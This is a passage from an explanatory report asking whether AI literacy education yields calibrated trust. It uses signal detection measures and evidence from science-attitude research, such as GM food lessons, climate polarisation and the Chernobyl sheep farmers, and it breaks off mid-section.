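# Does AI literacy education produce calibrated trust in AI systems?

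## What are AI literacy and calibrated trust, and how is calibration measured?

AI literacy means knowing how artificial intelligence (AI) systems work and fail, and being able to use them and judge their output. Governments, schools and employers teach it partly in the hope that people who understand AI will trust it neither too much nor too little. Researchers call trust calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is, so that people accept its output when it is right and reject it when it is wrong.

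Large language models have made the hope more pressing. These AI systems, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text and produce text. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that these models make false statements in the same fluent and often confident language as true ones. Readers therefore can't rely much on style and need another way to judge whether a statement is true.

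Polls show that people's trust in AI depends heavily on the task. Long and Magerko (2020) reasoned in *What is AI Literacy?* that accurate knowledge of which tasks AI does well can therefore help people decide when to trust it. They drew this inference from a literature review and did not test it.

### What AI literacy covers

Long and Magerko reviewed 150 documents, from course syllabuses to opinion polls, and defined AI literacy as a set of competencies that let people evaluate AI critically, communicate and collaborate with it effectively, and use it as a tool online, at home and at work. They list seventeen competencies under five questions: what AI is, what it can do, how it works, how people should use it and how people perceive it. Programming is not required. Some competencies are pieces of knowledge, such as knowing that computers often learn from data. The competency closest to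 trust is identifying which problems AI handles well or badly, and using that to decide when to use AI and when to use human skill.

Knowledge of what AI can and can't do well goes out of date. In 2020, Long and Magerko wrote that humans were still better at most tasks requiring creativity, emotion, knowledge transfer and social interaction. A student who learned this then and never updated it would now reject a lot of sound AI output.

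The other influential framework, from Ng and colleagues (2021), divides AI literacy into four domains: knowing and understanding AI, applying it, evaluating and creating it, and AI ethics. Of the 39 studies of university students that Jones reviewed in *On the Measurement of AI Literacy Among Students in Higher Education*, 29 cite Ng and colleagues, and 21 quote or draw on Long and Magerko's definition.

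Both frameworks count evaluation as part of literacy. But if people are AI-literate only when they judge AI well, then AI literacy produces good judgement by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. Researchers can test the narrower claim that people who have taken lessons about AI, or who know more about it, make better decisions about particular outputs.

### Self-reports and objective tests

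To test even the narrower claim, researchers need to measure what people know. They can use self-reports, in which people rate their own knowledge and skill, or objective tests, which have questions with right answers. Of the 39 studies that Jones reviewed, 38 used some form of self-report and only five used an objective test.

Self-reports and objective tests measure different things, so a student may rate her AI literacy highly and still answer test questions incorrectly. On a self-report, she might rate from one to seven how strongly she agrees that she can recognise the limits of an AI tool. On an objective test, she might have to choose among four explanations of why a language model can cite an article that does not exist.

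Self-ratings of AI literacy may differ from test scores for several reasons. People need some knowledge of a field to see how much they lack, so beginners may rate themselves highly. People who use a chatbot every day can easily mistake familiarity for understanding. A good course can raise a student's test score while lowering her self-rating, because she has found out how much there is to know. Self-reports measure AI literacy only as well as respondents can judge their own performance, an ability psychologists call metacognitive accuracy. Jones warns that the field's dependence on self-ratings may make AI literacy look higher than it is. The choice of measure also changes what surveys find about knowledge and trust.

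Objective tests are also limited, because a student can explain correctly how training data shape a model and still miss a wrong date in its answer to a history question. Researchers have to observe directly whether people accept the right outputs and reject the wrong ones.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, the extent to which a person expects an AI system to be right or to serve them well. Reliance is the behaviour of accepting a particular output. The distinction comes from research on autopilots, ships' navigation systems and factory controls. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) adopted a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes such as trust, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour such as reliance, as far as circumstances permit.

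Factors other than trust also affect whether people use a system. An operator may trust an automated system but leave it off because she has no time to turn it on, or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people also rely on AI to save time or reduce their workload, which they may do without trusting it much.

People's attitudes toward automation can differ greatly from their behaviour when using it. In a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, as reported by Lee and See, people who scored high on a questionnaire about their general readiness to trust automation caught 53.4% of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, while low scorers caught 18.7%. From the questionnaire scores alone, one would expect the reverse. This single result may not generalise, but it is a reason not to use trust ratings to predict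 behaviour.

Lee and See also distinguished calibration, resolution and specificity. Calibration, in their narrow sense, is a match between the level of trust and the system's capability. Resolution is how finely trust responds to differences in capability. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment, or to the whole system. A student who thinks a language model is right about 80% of the time may be correct overall. But if she trusts it equally for summaries and references, and it is much better at one of them, her trust has low specificity and will mislead her on both. Most writers on AI now use "calibrated trust" to include resolution and specificity.

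People who want to calibrate their trust in a system can draw on the three bases of trust that Lee and See name: its performance (its record of success and failure), its process (how it operates) and its purpose (why its designers built it). AI education has mostly taught process. Long and Magerko found that most research on AI education, at school and at university, focused on how AI works. Learning how AI works is an indirect way to find out how often a given tool fails, and on what tasks. Lee and See's caution that "the mere availability of information will not ensure appropriate trust" also applies to any curriculum.

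### Relying too much and too little

Over-reliance means accepting AI output that is wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who filed a court brief with six case citations that a language model had made up. Under-reliance means rejecting AI output that is right. Older research on automation uses the similar terms misuse and disuse. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned. Their example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the controllers' benefit.

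Two tendencies lead to such errors. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking and judging for oneself, and researchers have studied it at length in professionals. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to avoid an algorithm even when it does better than the alternative, often after seeing it make a mistake. Experiments have also found the opposite, a preference for algorithmic over human judgement. Irlenbusch (2026) concludes in *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, that whether people distrust algorithms or defer to them depends on the setting.

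People can over-rely on AI without automation bias, for example when they check an answer carefully but accept it because they miss a well-hidden error. Refusing to use AI is also not always a mistake. Irlenbusch points out that some people resist AI on principle, out of concern for human agency or dignity. A researcher who counts only accepted and rejected outputs would record this as under-reliance.

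### Discrimination and response bias

Anyone can reduce over-reliance by accepting fewer AI outputs overall, but this increases under-reliance, and a researcher who counts only the wrong outputs that people accept will not notice the increase. Signal detection theory, a standard tool of psychology, addresses this problem and applies wherever people have to tell two kinds of thing apart on imperfect evidence. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains how to compute its quantities. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the approach to people who oversee AI and have to tell right outputs from wrong ones.

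The calculation starts from two shares. H is the share of right outputs that a person accepts, and F is the share of wrong outputs that the same person accepts. The function z, the inverse of the normal distribution function, converts a share into a distance along a bell curve: z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The two measures are:

- discrimination, the ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
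- response bias, the general readiness to accept outputs whether right or wrong: c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Suppose each output gives the user an impression of how sound it is. Right outputs make a better impression on average, but impressions vary, so they form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for right outputs and one for wrong ones. The user accepts any output whose impression is above some cut-off. The measure d′ is the distance between the curves' peaks in standard deviations, and it is 0 for a user who cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones. The measure c is the cut-off's position relative to the midpoint between the peaks. It is negative for people who tend to accept outputs and positive for people who tend to reject them.

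### Three users of the same AI

A hypothetical AI answers 100 questions, 80 correctly and 20 incorrectly. User A accepts nearly every answer. User B starts out like A but becomes more careful after hearing a warning that AI makes mistakes. User C accepts as many correct answers as A and as few incorrect ones as B.

| User | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | H | F | d′ | c | Good decisions (of 100) |
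|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 14 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 81 |
| B | 55 | 6 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 69 |
| C | 75 | 6 | 0.94 | 0.30 | 2.1 | −0.5 | 89 |

B accepts 6 wrong answers where A accepts 14, but B also rejects 25 right answers where A rejects 5, and the two have the same d′. The warning made B more sceptical but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Only C, with twice the d′, has improved at that. Evaluations of any lesson, course or warning about AI should therefore test whether it turns people like A into people like B or people like C.

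B's scepticism is sometimes worthwhile, even though B makes fewer good decisions than A, and fewer than someone who accepts all 100 answers and so gets 80 right. Counting good decisions treats the two kinds of error as equally harmful. If accepting a wrong answer instead does k times as much harm as rejecting a right one, A's errors do 14k + 5 units of harm, B's do 6k + 25 and C's do 6k + 5. B then does less harm than A when k exceeds 2.5, which it might well if the answers concerned drug doses. C does less harm than either for any positive k.

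The theory also gives the best cut-off for a person whose discrimination stays the same. For this AI, which gives four right answers for every wrong one, it is c = ln(k/4)/d′, where k is how harmful accepting a wrong answer is relative to rejecting a right one. With a d′ of 1.0, the best c is about −1.4 when the two errors are equally harmful, which is even more accepting than A's cut-off. When k is 4, the best c is 0, which is B's cut-off. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) similarly defines over-reliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes and reflexive suspicion as one too strict. (It counts catching an error as a "hit", which reverses the sign of c but doesn't change d′.) A warning can therefore help when people accept answers too readily for the stakes, but the benefit is limited, and the warning does harm when people carry the same suspicion over to a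 more reliable tool or a less risky task.

### What trust scores and acceptance rates miss

Many studies of trust in AI ask people how much they trust it and report the average. A fall in that average after a lesson would fit either B or C, since both accept fewer answers than A. The average could also stay the same if the over-trusting half of a class became warier and the distrustful half came to trust AI more. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately. People can express high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them.

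Acceptance rates have the same weakness, although they record behaviour. Someone who accepted 80 of the 100 answers at random would, on average, accept 64 right answers and 16 wrong ones. Their acceptance rate would equal the AI's 80% accuracy, but their d′ would be 0. Eight of the 22 experiments reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often people switched to its answer. Neither measure accounts for whether the AI was right.

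Even d′ does not show how a person tells the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. A historian who already knows the answers will accept the AI's right dates and reject its wrong ones without knowing anything about AI. For this reason, 20 of the 22 experiments had people answer first, then see the AI's advice, then decide again. From such data, researchers can compute two shares, for which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched answers, among those where the person was initially wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept their answer, among those where the person was initially right and the AI was wrong. For yes-or-no questions on which the person and the AI initially disagreed, relative AI reliance equals H and relative self-reliance equals 1 − F.

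*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to ten existing datasets, with over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people on tasks such as identifying skin cancer, spotting deepfake videos and predicting rearrest. The AI was right in 77% of cases. When the AI was right and the person had first disagreed, the person switched to its answer only 34% of the time. When the AI was wrong and the person had first been right, the person switched 20% of the time. These pooled rates correspond to a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about +0.6. They are not comparable with the figures for A, B and C, which also include answers that the user agreed with from the start. These results suggest that people are poor at telling when an AI that contradicts them is right, and that they tend to keep their first answer.

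In one of the datasets, people had to spot fake hotel reviews. On their own they were right 51% of the time, barely better than chance, while the AI was right 87% of the time. Berger and colleagues calculate that taking more of the AI's advice would have made these people much more accurate, even if they got no better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. Teaching them to be more sceptical of the AI would have made them less accurate. The pattern may differ with language models, because people often consult them before forming a view and so have no first answer to defend.

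Experiments also often contain few wrong outputs, so one more mistake can change the result noticeably. If B had accepted 7 wrong answers, d′ would drop from 1.0 to about 0.9. If a person accepts every right output, z(H) is infinite, so researchers usually add a half to each count. An estimate for a single student after a short exercise is therefore rough, and comparisons between groups are more reliable.

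### Questions without a right answer

All of this assumes that someone can tell which outputs were right. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that this assumption fails for many real decisions. In their example, a hiker in fog, with a storm coming, asks an AI tool which of two paths to take. The tool recommends the shorter path, which has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The advice was correct about distance, and trust in it was in that sense well placed, but the hiker needed to ask whether distance was the right concern, or whether to wait or turn back. Benk and Sokol accept calibration as a goal for well-defined problems but argue that researchers have overextended it to ill-defined ones, where goals shift and nobody can check the answer.

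The objection is correct that the measure has a limited range. People now ask language models about careers, friendships and moral choices, and no one can calculate an H or an F for advice on whether to leave a job. But AI literacy education should still be tested on subjects with right answers, such as dates, diagnoses and computer code, where people can check an output and learn from the result. If teaching does not improve discrimination there, there is little reason to expect it to do so where nobody can check.

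## Does knowing more science change what people think of it?

From the 1980s on, many scientists and officials hoped that people who knew more science would think better of it, just as some now hope that lessons about AI will lead people to trust it as much as it deserves. Researchers have tested the earlier hope in hundreds of surveys and a smaller number of experiments.

Critics gave the name "deficit model" to the idea that people doubt science because they know too little about it, and that teaching them would fix this. *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008) describes the model as claiming that people resist technologies such as nuclear power and genetic engineering out of ignorance, superstition and fear. According to the model, if they understood the science, they would be much less sceptical and would agree more often with experts.

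Surveys can show whether people who know more science also view it more favourably, but an experiment is needed to show whether teaching people science changes their view of it.

### The Bodmer report and the science quiz

The best-known British statement of the hope is the Royal Society's *The Public Understanding of Science* (1985), usually called the Bodmer report after the geneticist Walter Bodmer, who chaired the group that wrote it. Bodmer's group argued that better public understanding would make the country more prosperous and improve public and private decisions. They warned that hostility or indifference to science weakened British industry. They wanted all pupils to study science until 16, newspapers to print more of it, and scientists to treat explaining their work to the public as a duty. Jane Gregory recounts on the news site SciDev.Net that the report led to a Committee on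 the Public Understanding of Science, which ran a book prize and media training, and to a programme of social research.

Bodmer's group made a more cautious claim than the deficit model. They wrote that wider understanding of an issue "will not automatically lead to a consensus about the best answer", and expected only that decisions would be better informed. They also noted that nobody had tested whether people use what they know about science when forming opinions on public issues, and asked research councils to fund studies of this.

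Bodmer's group did have some evidence, including an American survey from 1982. Among the fifth of respondents who were most interested in science and knew most about it, 90% thought the benefits of research had outweighed the harms. Among the least interested three-fifths, 66% thought so. Bodmer's group concluded that the people closest to science appreciated its value most and understood its limitations best, which comes close to what this report calls calibrated trust. But the survey grouped people by interest and knowledge together, so it could not show which of the two was associated with the favourable view.

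Until 1988, the main American surveys relied mostly on self-reports of scientific knowledge. That year the American researcher Jon Miller, working with John Durant and colleagues in Britain, developed a better measure, a quiz of textbook facts that became known as the Oxford scale. Respondents say whether statements such as "all radioactivity is man-made" or "antibiotics kill viruses as well as bacteria" are true or false (both are false), or that they don't know. Research on public knowledge of science thus moved to objective tests within about ten years of those surveys starting, but most research on AI literacy has not yet done so.

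*What can we learn from 25 years of PUS survey research?* (Bauer, Allum and Miller, 2007) sums up the assumption of that period as "the more you know, the more you love it". It also points out that Jon Miller's 1983 definition of scientific literacy was circular. The definition required people to appreciate the positive outcomes of science, so nobody who knew a lot of science and disapproved of it could count as literate. Definitions of AI literacy that include good judgement of AI have the same flaw.

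By 2000, official opinion in Britain had turned against the deficit model. The Royal Society, revisiting the Bodmer report in 2026, recalled that a House of Lords committee had criticised the model for treating the public as passive recipients of expert knowledge. In the foreword to the Office of Science and Technology and the Wellcome Trust's *Science and the Public* (2000), the science minister and the Trust's director called the model "less relevant today" and looked forward to more engagement with the public. Much of this criticism concerned how scientists treated people. The sociologist Brian Wynne argued that when scientists distrust the public as ignorant, the public comes to distrust them. He may well be right, but his argument does not show whether people who know more science like it better.

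### What 193 surveys found

Allum and colleagues collected 193 national surveys from 40 countries, covering 1989 to 2004. They worked from the raw answers instead of published results to analyse every survey the same way and avoid the bias that arises when journals prefer positive findings. For each survey, they estimated how well people's quiz scores predicted their attitudes, comparing people of the same age, sex and education. Many surveys asked about several subjects, so this produced 499 estimates.

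The average coefficient was 0.08, but it was 0.14 for general quiz scores and attitudes to science in general. A coefficient of 0.14 means that someone who scores one standard deviation above average on the quiz is, on average, 0.14 standard deviations more favourable to science than an otherwise similar person with an average score.

This difference is small in practice. If attitudes follow a bell curve, someone one standard deviation above average in knowledge, at about the 84th percentile, has an expected attitude at about the 56th percentile, compared with the 50th for someone of average knowledge. If we treat 0.14 as a simple correlation, the person who knows more science also likes it more in about 54 of 100 randomly chosen pairs, and knowledge accounts for about 2% of the variation in attitudes.

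The true link is probably somewhat stronger, because short quizzes measure knowledge imprecisely and random error pulls correlations towards zero. If the quiz and the attitude scale each had a reliability of 0.6, meaning that 60% of the variation in scores was real, correcting for the noise would raise the correlation from 0.14 to about 0.23. Knowledge would still leave about 95% of the variation in attitudes unexplained.

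The link also depends on the subject. The table gives the coefficient for each pairing of quiz and attitude, as implied by Allum and colleagues' model. Genetically modified (GM) food comes from plants or animals whose genes scientists have altered.

| Attitude to | General science quiz | Biology and genetics quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Science in general | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Genetic medicine | 0.22 | 0.12 |
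| Nuclear power | 0.12 | no data |
| GM food | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Environmental science | −0.03 | 0.12 |

The figures for genetic medicine are imprecise, and the 0.22 is not statistically distinguishable from 0.14. General knowledge barely predicts what people think of GM food, while knowledge of genetics predicts it slightly better. Allum and colleagues take this as a sign that knowledge matters more when it concerns the thing people are judging. By the same logic, knowing that someone took a general course on how AI works may tell us little about what they will think of a particular AI tool.

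Environmental science does not fit this explanation well, as Allum and colleagues acknowledge. The gap between the two quizzes is widest there, although the biology quiz is mostly about genes rather than the environment. The figure of −0.03 is also hard to interpret, partly because one statement researchers used to measure the attitude was that science will fix environmental problems without people having to live very differently. A well-informed person has good reasons to disagree, but disagreeing presumably counts as being less favourable to science. Scales like this measure how much people approve of science, and more approval does not always reflect better judgement. The same problem affects surveys that treat rising trust in AI as a success.

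The link between knowledge and attitudes varied less by country than by subject. Only about 10% of the variation among the 499 estimates was between countries, while 88% was between estimates from the same survey, such as one on nuclear power and one on GM food. Across 40 countries, Allum and colleagues found that the link was slightly stronger where more young people went on to higher education, but they found no effect of national income. An earlier study of eleven European countries had suggested that the link was weaker in the richest ones, where people take science for granted and question it more.

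### What a survey of 144 countries added

Most of those 40 countries were rich or middle-income democracies. *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024) used a 2018 survey of 149,014 people in 144 countries. In every country except Morocco, people with the highest science knowledge viewed science more favourably than those with the lowest. After the researchers adjusted for personal and national characteristics such as income and schooling, the standardised coefficient for science knowledge was 0.158, close to the earlier 0.14.

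Surveys rarely find the same pattern in so many countries, so the link between science knowledge and attitudes toward science is hard to dismiss as specific to Western countries. But the link is still weak, and hardly stronger than before.

The measure of knowledge was also limited to three questions: whether studying diseases is part of science, whether respondents said they had understood a definition of science that the interviewer had just read out, and whether they had ever heard of a vaccine. Sturgis and colleagues acknowledge that these questions were not designed to measure scientific literacy, and argue that a better test would probably show a stronger link. That is plausible if the measurement errors are random. But someone who has never heard of a vaccine may also have benefited little from science, and so have little reason to agree that scientists' work helps "people like you",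 as one of the attitude questions asked. Adjusting for income and schooling removes only part of this problem.

The survey also asked people how much they thought they knew about science. These self-ratings predicted favourable attitudes too, and each measure did so even after the researchers controlled for the other. Self-ratings therefore reflect something besides knowledge, which may include confidence. Fonseca, Pettitt and colleagues (2023) found in *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding* that people at the extremes are confident they understand science, even when they have no good reason to be.

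### Contested research

People's general attitude to science is a poor guide to what they think of a particular line of research. *The relationship between knowledge and attitudes in the public understanding of science* (Evans and Durant, 1995) found that, in a sample of over 2,000 British people, those who understood more science were slightly more favourable to it in general. The results varied for specific fields, and people who knew more science were less favourable to research with human embryos.

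On the evidence of Evans and Durant, knowing more science did not make people more favourable to embryo research, and a person can object to it because they know how an embryo develops. This is awkward for the deficit model, because the Bodmer report used embryo research as one of the cases for its argument. Bodmer's group complained that the public wanted treatments for infertility but opposed the embryo research that made them possible, and that nobody could reach a balanced judgement without understanding how the two were connected. They added that society might still decide on moral grounds that the ends did not justify the means.

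The result comes from one country and one set of questions about textbook science, and a correlation cannot show that the knowledge caused the opposition. Sturgis and colleagues mention another negative link, from a study in which people who knew more about the science of biofuels saw greater risks in them. Citing the US National Academies' 2016 report on science literacy and other work, they note that negative links are less common than positive ones and appear mostly in particular groups, or on subjects that people dispute on political or ethical grounds. Religious and political commitments seem to affect how people interpret what they know.

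### What happens when researchers teach people

Even a strong correlation would not show that teaching people science changes their attitudes to it. People who already like science may read more about it, and a parent who is an engineer may pass on both knowledge and enthusiasm. Sturgis and colleagues say their data cannot rule out such explanations. To test whether teaching has an effect, researchers have to teach some people and not others, then compare their attitudes.

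McPhetres, Rutjens and colleagues (2019) tested this with American undergraduates in *Modifying attitudes about modified foods*. They recruited 231 students, of whom 160 entered the main analysis, and randomly assigned them to online lessons about GM technology or nutrition. Students took a survey every week for five weeks. Weeks two to four also included lessons made up of free videos and infographics, and each of these sessions took about 20 minutes. The GM lessons explained genes, DNA and how scientists modify them. The researchers chose materials that did not call GM food safe or unsafe and that encouraged students to make up their own minds.

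By the fifth week, students who had learned about GM technology were 0.41 standard deviations more favourable to GM food than those who had learned about nutrition. This puts the average student in the GM group at about the 66th percentile of the nutrition group. The GM group also rated GM food 0.35 standard deviations less risky and was more willing to eat it.

| Average score | GM lessons, week 1 | GM lessons, week 5 | Nutrition lessons, week 1 | Nutrition lessons, week 5 |
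|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable attitude to GM food | 4.60 | 5.06 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Perceived risk | 3.67 | 3.07 | 3.64 | 3.52 |
| Knowledge (of 14 questions) | 4.77 | 6.32 | 4.48 | 5.20 |

So teaching can change attitudes, and here it took little effort, but it is less clear that the change came from knowledge. The GM group ended up 0.51 standard deviations ahead in knowledge. In an earlier survey of 677 Americans by the same researchers, one standard deviation more knowledge of GM technology went with attitudes 0.22 standard deviations more favourable. At that rate, the students' extra knowledge should have moved their attitudes by about 0.11 standard deviations, but their attitudes moved almost four times as much.

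The quiz may have missed much of what the students learned. The lessons may also have changed attitudes in other ways, such as by making GM technology familiar or by letting students guess what the researchers hoped to find. In an exploratory analysis, the lessons raised the quiz scores of students who had started with little knowledge but not those of students who had started with a lot. If gaining knowledge changed students' attitudes, the attitudes of the well-informed students should have changed less. McPhetres and colleagues found no statistically clear difference of this kind, but their sample was too small to rule one out.

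The effect also had limits. A reaction-time test of whether students associated GM food with pleasant or unpleasant things showed no change. The final survey came about a week after the last lesson, so we don't know whether the new attitudes lasted longer than that. The participants were undergraduates earning course credit, and few of them probably had strong views to defend, since opinions on GM food follow political lines less closely than opinions on climate change do.

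Climate change is therefore a harder test, and teaching worked here too. *Climate Change Conceptual Change* (Ranney and Clark, 2016) reports seven experiments, which found that almost no Americans could explain the basic mechanism of global warming: greenhouse gases let sunlight in but absorb much of the heat that the Earth gives off. After 2 to 45 minutes of teaching about the physics and chemistry, people understood it better, and the improvement lasted. Both conservatives and liberals also became more likely to accept that climate change is happening. In another experiment, reading seven relevant statistics also made people more accepting.

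Both sets of experiments began with people who knew very little about the specific subject, so they had a lot to learn. Both also taught people how something works, which gives them a reason to believe the conclusion. Someone who understands how carbon dioxide traps heat, for example, can see why adding more of it warms the planet. The Oxford scale instead asks for scattered facts, such as whether the centre of the Earth is hot, and knowing that gives people no reason to think better of science.

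Ranney and Clark, however, measured whether people accepted a factual claim, and the mechanism is direct evidence for that claim. Whether to eat GM food or allow research on embryos also depends on a person's values, so there is less reason to expect facts to settle those questions.

How teachers present the material seems to matter as well. McPhetres and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which Lynn Frewer and colleagues told people that GM food was low in risk or listed its benefits, and opinions became more polarised. McPhetres and colleagues think their own lessons worked better because they explained the science without pushing a conclusion. No experiment has compared the two approaches on the same people, so their explanation remains a reasonable guess.

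### Moving attitudes and improving judgement

Ranney and Clark's seventh experiment is the most important one for calibrated trust. They gave people misleading statistics about climate change, and people's acceptance of climate change fell, while confidence in their own knowledge dropped sharply. Information changed people's minds whether it was representative or misleading.

Research on teaching and attitudes has not shown whether lessons make students better at judging evidence or just readier to believe what they are told. In the experiments where teaching changed attitudes, the accurate lesson always pointed towards greater acceptance, of GM food or of climate science, so either kind of student would have given the same answers. In signal detection terms, the lessons may have shifted response bias (c) without improving discrimination (d′). To tell the two apart, researchers would have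 to show people a mixture of sound and unsound claims after the lesson and see which ones they accepted.

The difference matters less in practice for climate science, because the mainstream conclusion is right and greater acceptance brings people closer to it. It matters much more for AI, because AI output is sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

### How strong a claim the evidence supports

Teaching people about a scientific topic can change their attitudes to it, although people who study science communication often say that knowledge alone rarely does. An hour of lessons made students noticeably more favourable to GM food, and a few minutes on the greenhouse effect made both conservatives and liberals more accepting of climate change. Sturgis and Allum (2004) had already concluded from survey data that knowledge is an important influence on attitudes, though in a more complicated way than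 the deficit model suggests.

There is good evidence that raising general scientific knowledge is a weak way to change what people think of science. People who know more science tend to view it more favourably almost everywhere, but the link is small, and nobody knows how much of it is causal. *Learning to support science*, a study of American adults, also describes the relationship between scientific literacy and support for science as small. Sturgis and colleagues, who have done as much as anyone to establish the link, judge that studies of information provision give "(at best) mixed support" to the idea that education can remove scepticism.

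General knowledge of science seems to make little difference to people's general attitudes toward science, and it is an unreliable guide to their views on a particular technology, especially one they judge on moral grounds. Short, neutral teaching about how a specific thing works can moderately change attitudes toward it, at least for a while and among people who knew little about it before.

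## Why does knowledge move attitudes so little, and what does that predict for AI literacy?

People who know more about science think only slightly better of it, and researchers have proposed several reasons. People may fit facts to the values of their group. They may judge the institutions behind the science more than the science itself. They may gain confidence faster than skill, or disagree about matters that facts can't settle. More than one of these explanations can be true, and each leads to a prediction about AI literacy. The evidence comes from subjects such as climate change, radioactive fallout and GM food, so the predictions are inferences that researchers still have to test on AI users.

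### Fitting facts to the group

If people worry too little about climate change because they don't understand the science, those who know more science should worry more. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) tested this in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, using a representative sample of 1,540 American adults. Participants rated the risk from climate change from 0 to 10, took a science quiz, solved fourteen word problems that measured numeracy (the ability to understand and use numbers), and answered questions about their values. Kahan and colleagues then compared "hierarchical individualists", who accept social ranks and dislike collective interference with individual choices, with "egalitarian communitarians", who want less inequality and more attention to collective needs.

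Concern about climate change was almost unrelated to knowledge overall. Its correlation was −0.05 with quiz scores and −0.09 with numeracy. According to the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight*, a web page by Kahan's research group, less concerned people got 12.6 of 22 questions right on average and more concerned people got 12.3. Concern differed greatly between people with different values. Hierarchical individualists rated the risk at 3.15 and egalitarian communitarians rated it at 7.4.

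The two groups were also further apart among people who knew more. Knowledge and numeracy together correlated with concern at +0.08 among egalitarian communitarians and −0.12 among hierarchical individualists. If scores and ratings vary about as much within each group as in the whole sample, the gap is about 1.4 points wider among people one standard deviation above average in knowledge than among people one standard deviation below. That difference is modest compared with the average gap of more than four points.

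Kahan and colleagues explain the pattern by social incentives. One person's opinion has no effect on the climate, but it can lose them friends. An oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who worries about warming may lose his colleagues' goodwill, and so may an English professor in Boston who calls it a hoax. Both do better by agreeing with the people around them, and people who know more science are better able to defend their group's position.

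Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, checked whether this happens on other subjects, using large American surveys from 2006 and 2010. People with more education or science knowledge were more divided along political or religious lines on stem cell research, the Big Bang, human evolution and climate change, but not on GM food or nanotechnology. People also argued about those two technologies, but the arguments had not become part of wider political and religious conflicts. The climate result is the least secure of the six because it comes from only 141 people.

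Critics mostly dispute the idea that skilled reasoners use their skill to defend their side. An experiment by Kahan and others seemed to show this. People had to do some arithmetic to interpret a small table of results from a gun control study, and numerate people did better than others only when the correct answer suited their politics. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, repeated the experiment with 2,355 Americans and five political issues. People were 9 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics, so politics did bias them. But numerate people did better than others whether or not the answer suited them. *Motivated reasoning about climate change* likewise reports that more numerate people were less biased overall and no more inclined to favour their own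 side.

In *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication*, Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres object that researchers have generalised from a few unusual issues. They asked two American samples about 17 scientific topics that people believed to be politically divisive. Republicans and Democrats disagreed very little on most of them, and basic science knowledge was the most consistent predictor of what people believed.

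These results can be reconciled. Stagnaro and colleagues tested how well people read one table, whereas Kahan and colleagues asked about beliefs people had formed over years, influenced by friends, newspapers and politicians. A person can read a table honestly and still hold the views of their group. The gap could also widen for a simpler reason, even if educated people are no better at twisting evidence. Drummond and Fischhoff suggest that educated people are more likely to know which side their party or church has taken.

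The pattern may also be partly specific to the United States. Time's *This Factor Predicts What People Think About Climate Change* describes research in 119 countries, where education was a key determinant of how people saw climate risks in 62% of them. In the United States, party and ideology mattered more. Ellwood (2020), in *The link between education and support for climate change is weaker*, reports research in over 60 countries, where the link between education and climate views depended on people's ideology and on how developed their country was.

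For AI, then, much depends on whether political groups have taken opposing positions on it.

The first prediction is that people who know more about AI will be more divided along party lines over how risky or trustworthy it is than people who know less, but only where AI has become a partisan issue.

One of Drummond and Fischhoff's results is a reason to be cautious about this prediction. Knowledge of the specific topic, which is closer to AI literacy than a general science quiz, was not linked to polarisation on either of the two issues where they could measure it, one of which was climate change, with 141 respondents.

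### Judging the institution

In May 1986, rain carried radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills of Cumbria in northern England. Scientists said it would have no effects there. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep from the affected areas. Scientists expected the ban to last about three weeks, but the government then extended it indefinitely. *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (Wynne, 1992) studied how the sheep farmers responded. Wynne and his colleagues conducted over 50 interviews, each lasting one to two hours, with farmers and their wives, officials, scientists and others.

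The scientists had relied on research on alkaline clay soils, which bind caesium so that plants can't absorb it. The Cumbrian hills have acid, peaty soil, where caesium stays mobile and passes from soil to grass to sheep and back. Officials advised farmers to keep their lambs until the contamination fell. It didn't fall, and farmers who followed the advice lost money. Scientists also fenced sheep into small plots to test whether spreading a mineral on the ground would reduce contamination. Farmers warned that hill sheep lose condition when fenced in. The scientists ignored them, and later quietly abandoned the experiment for the reasons the farmers had given.

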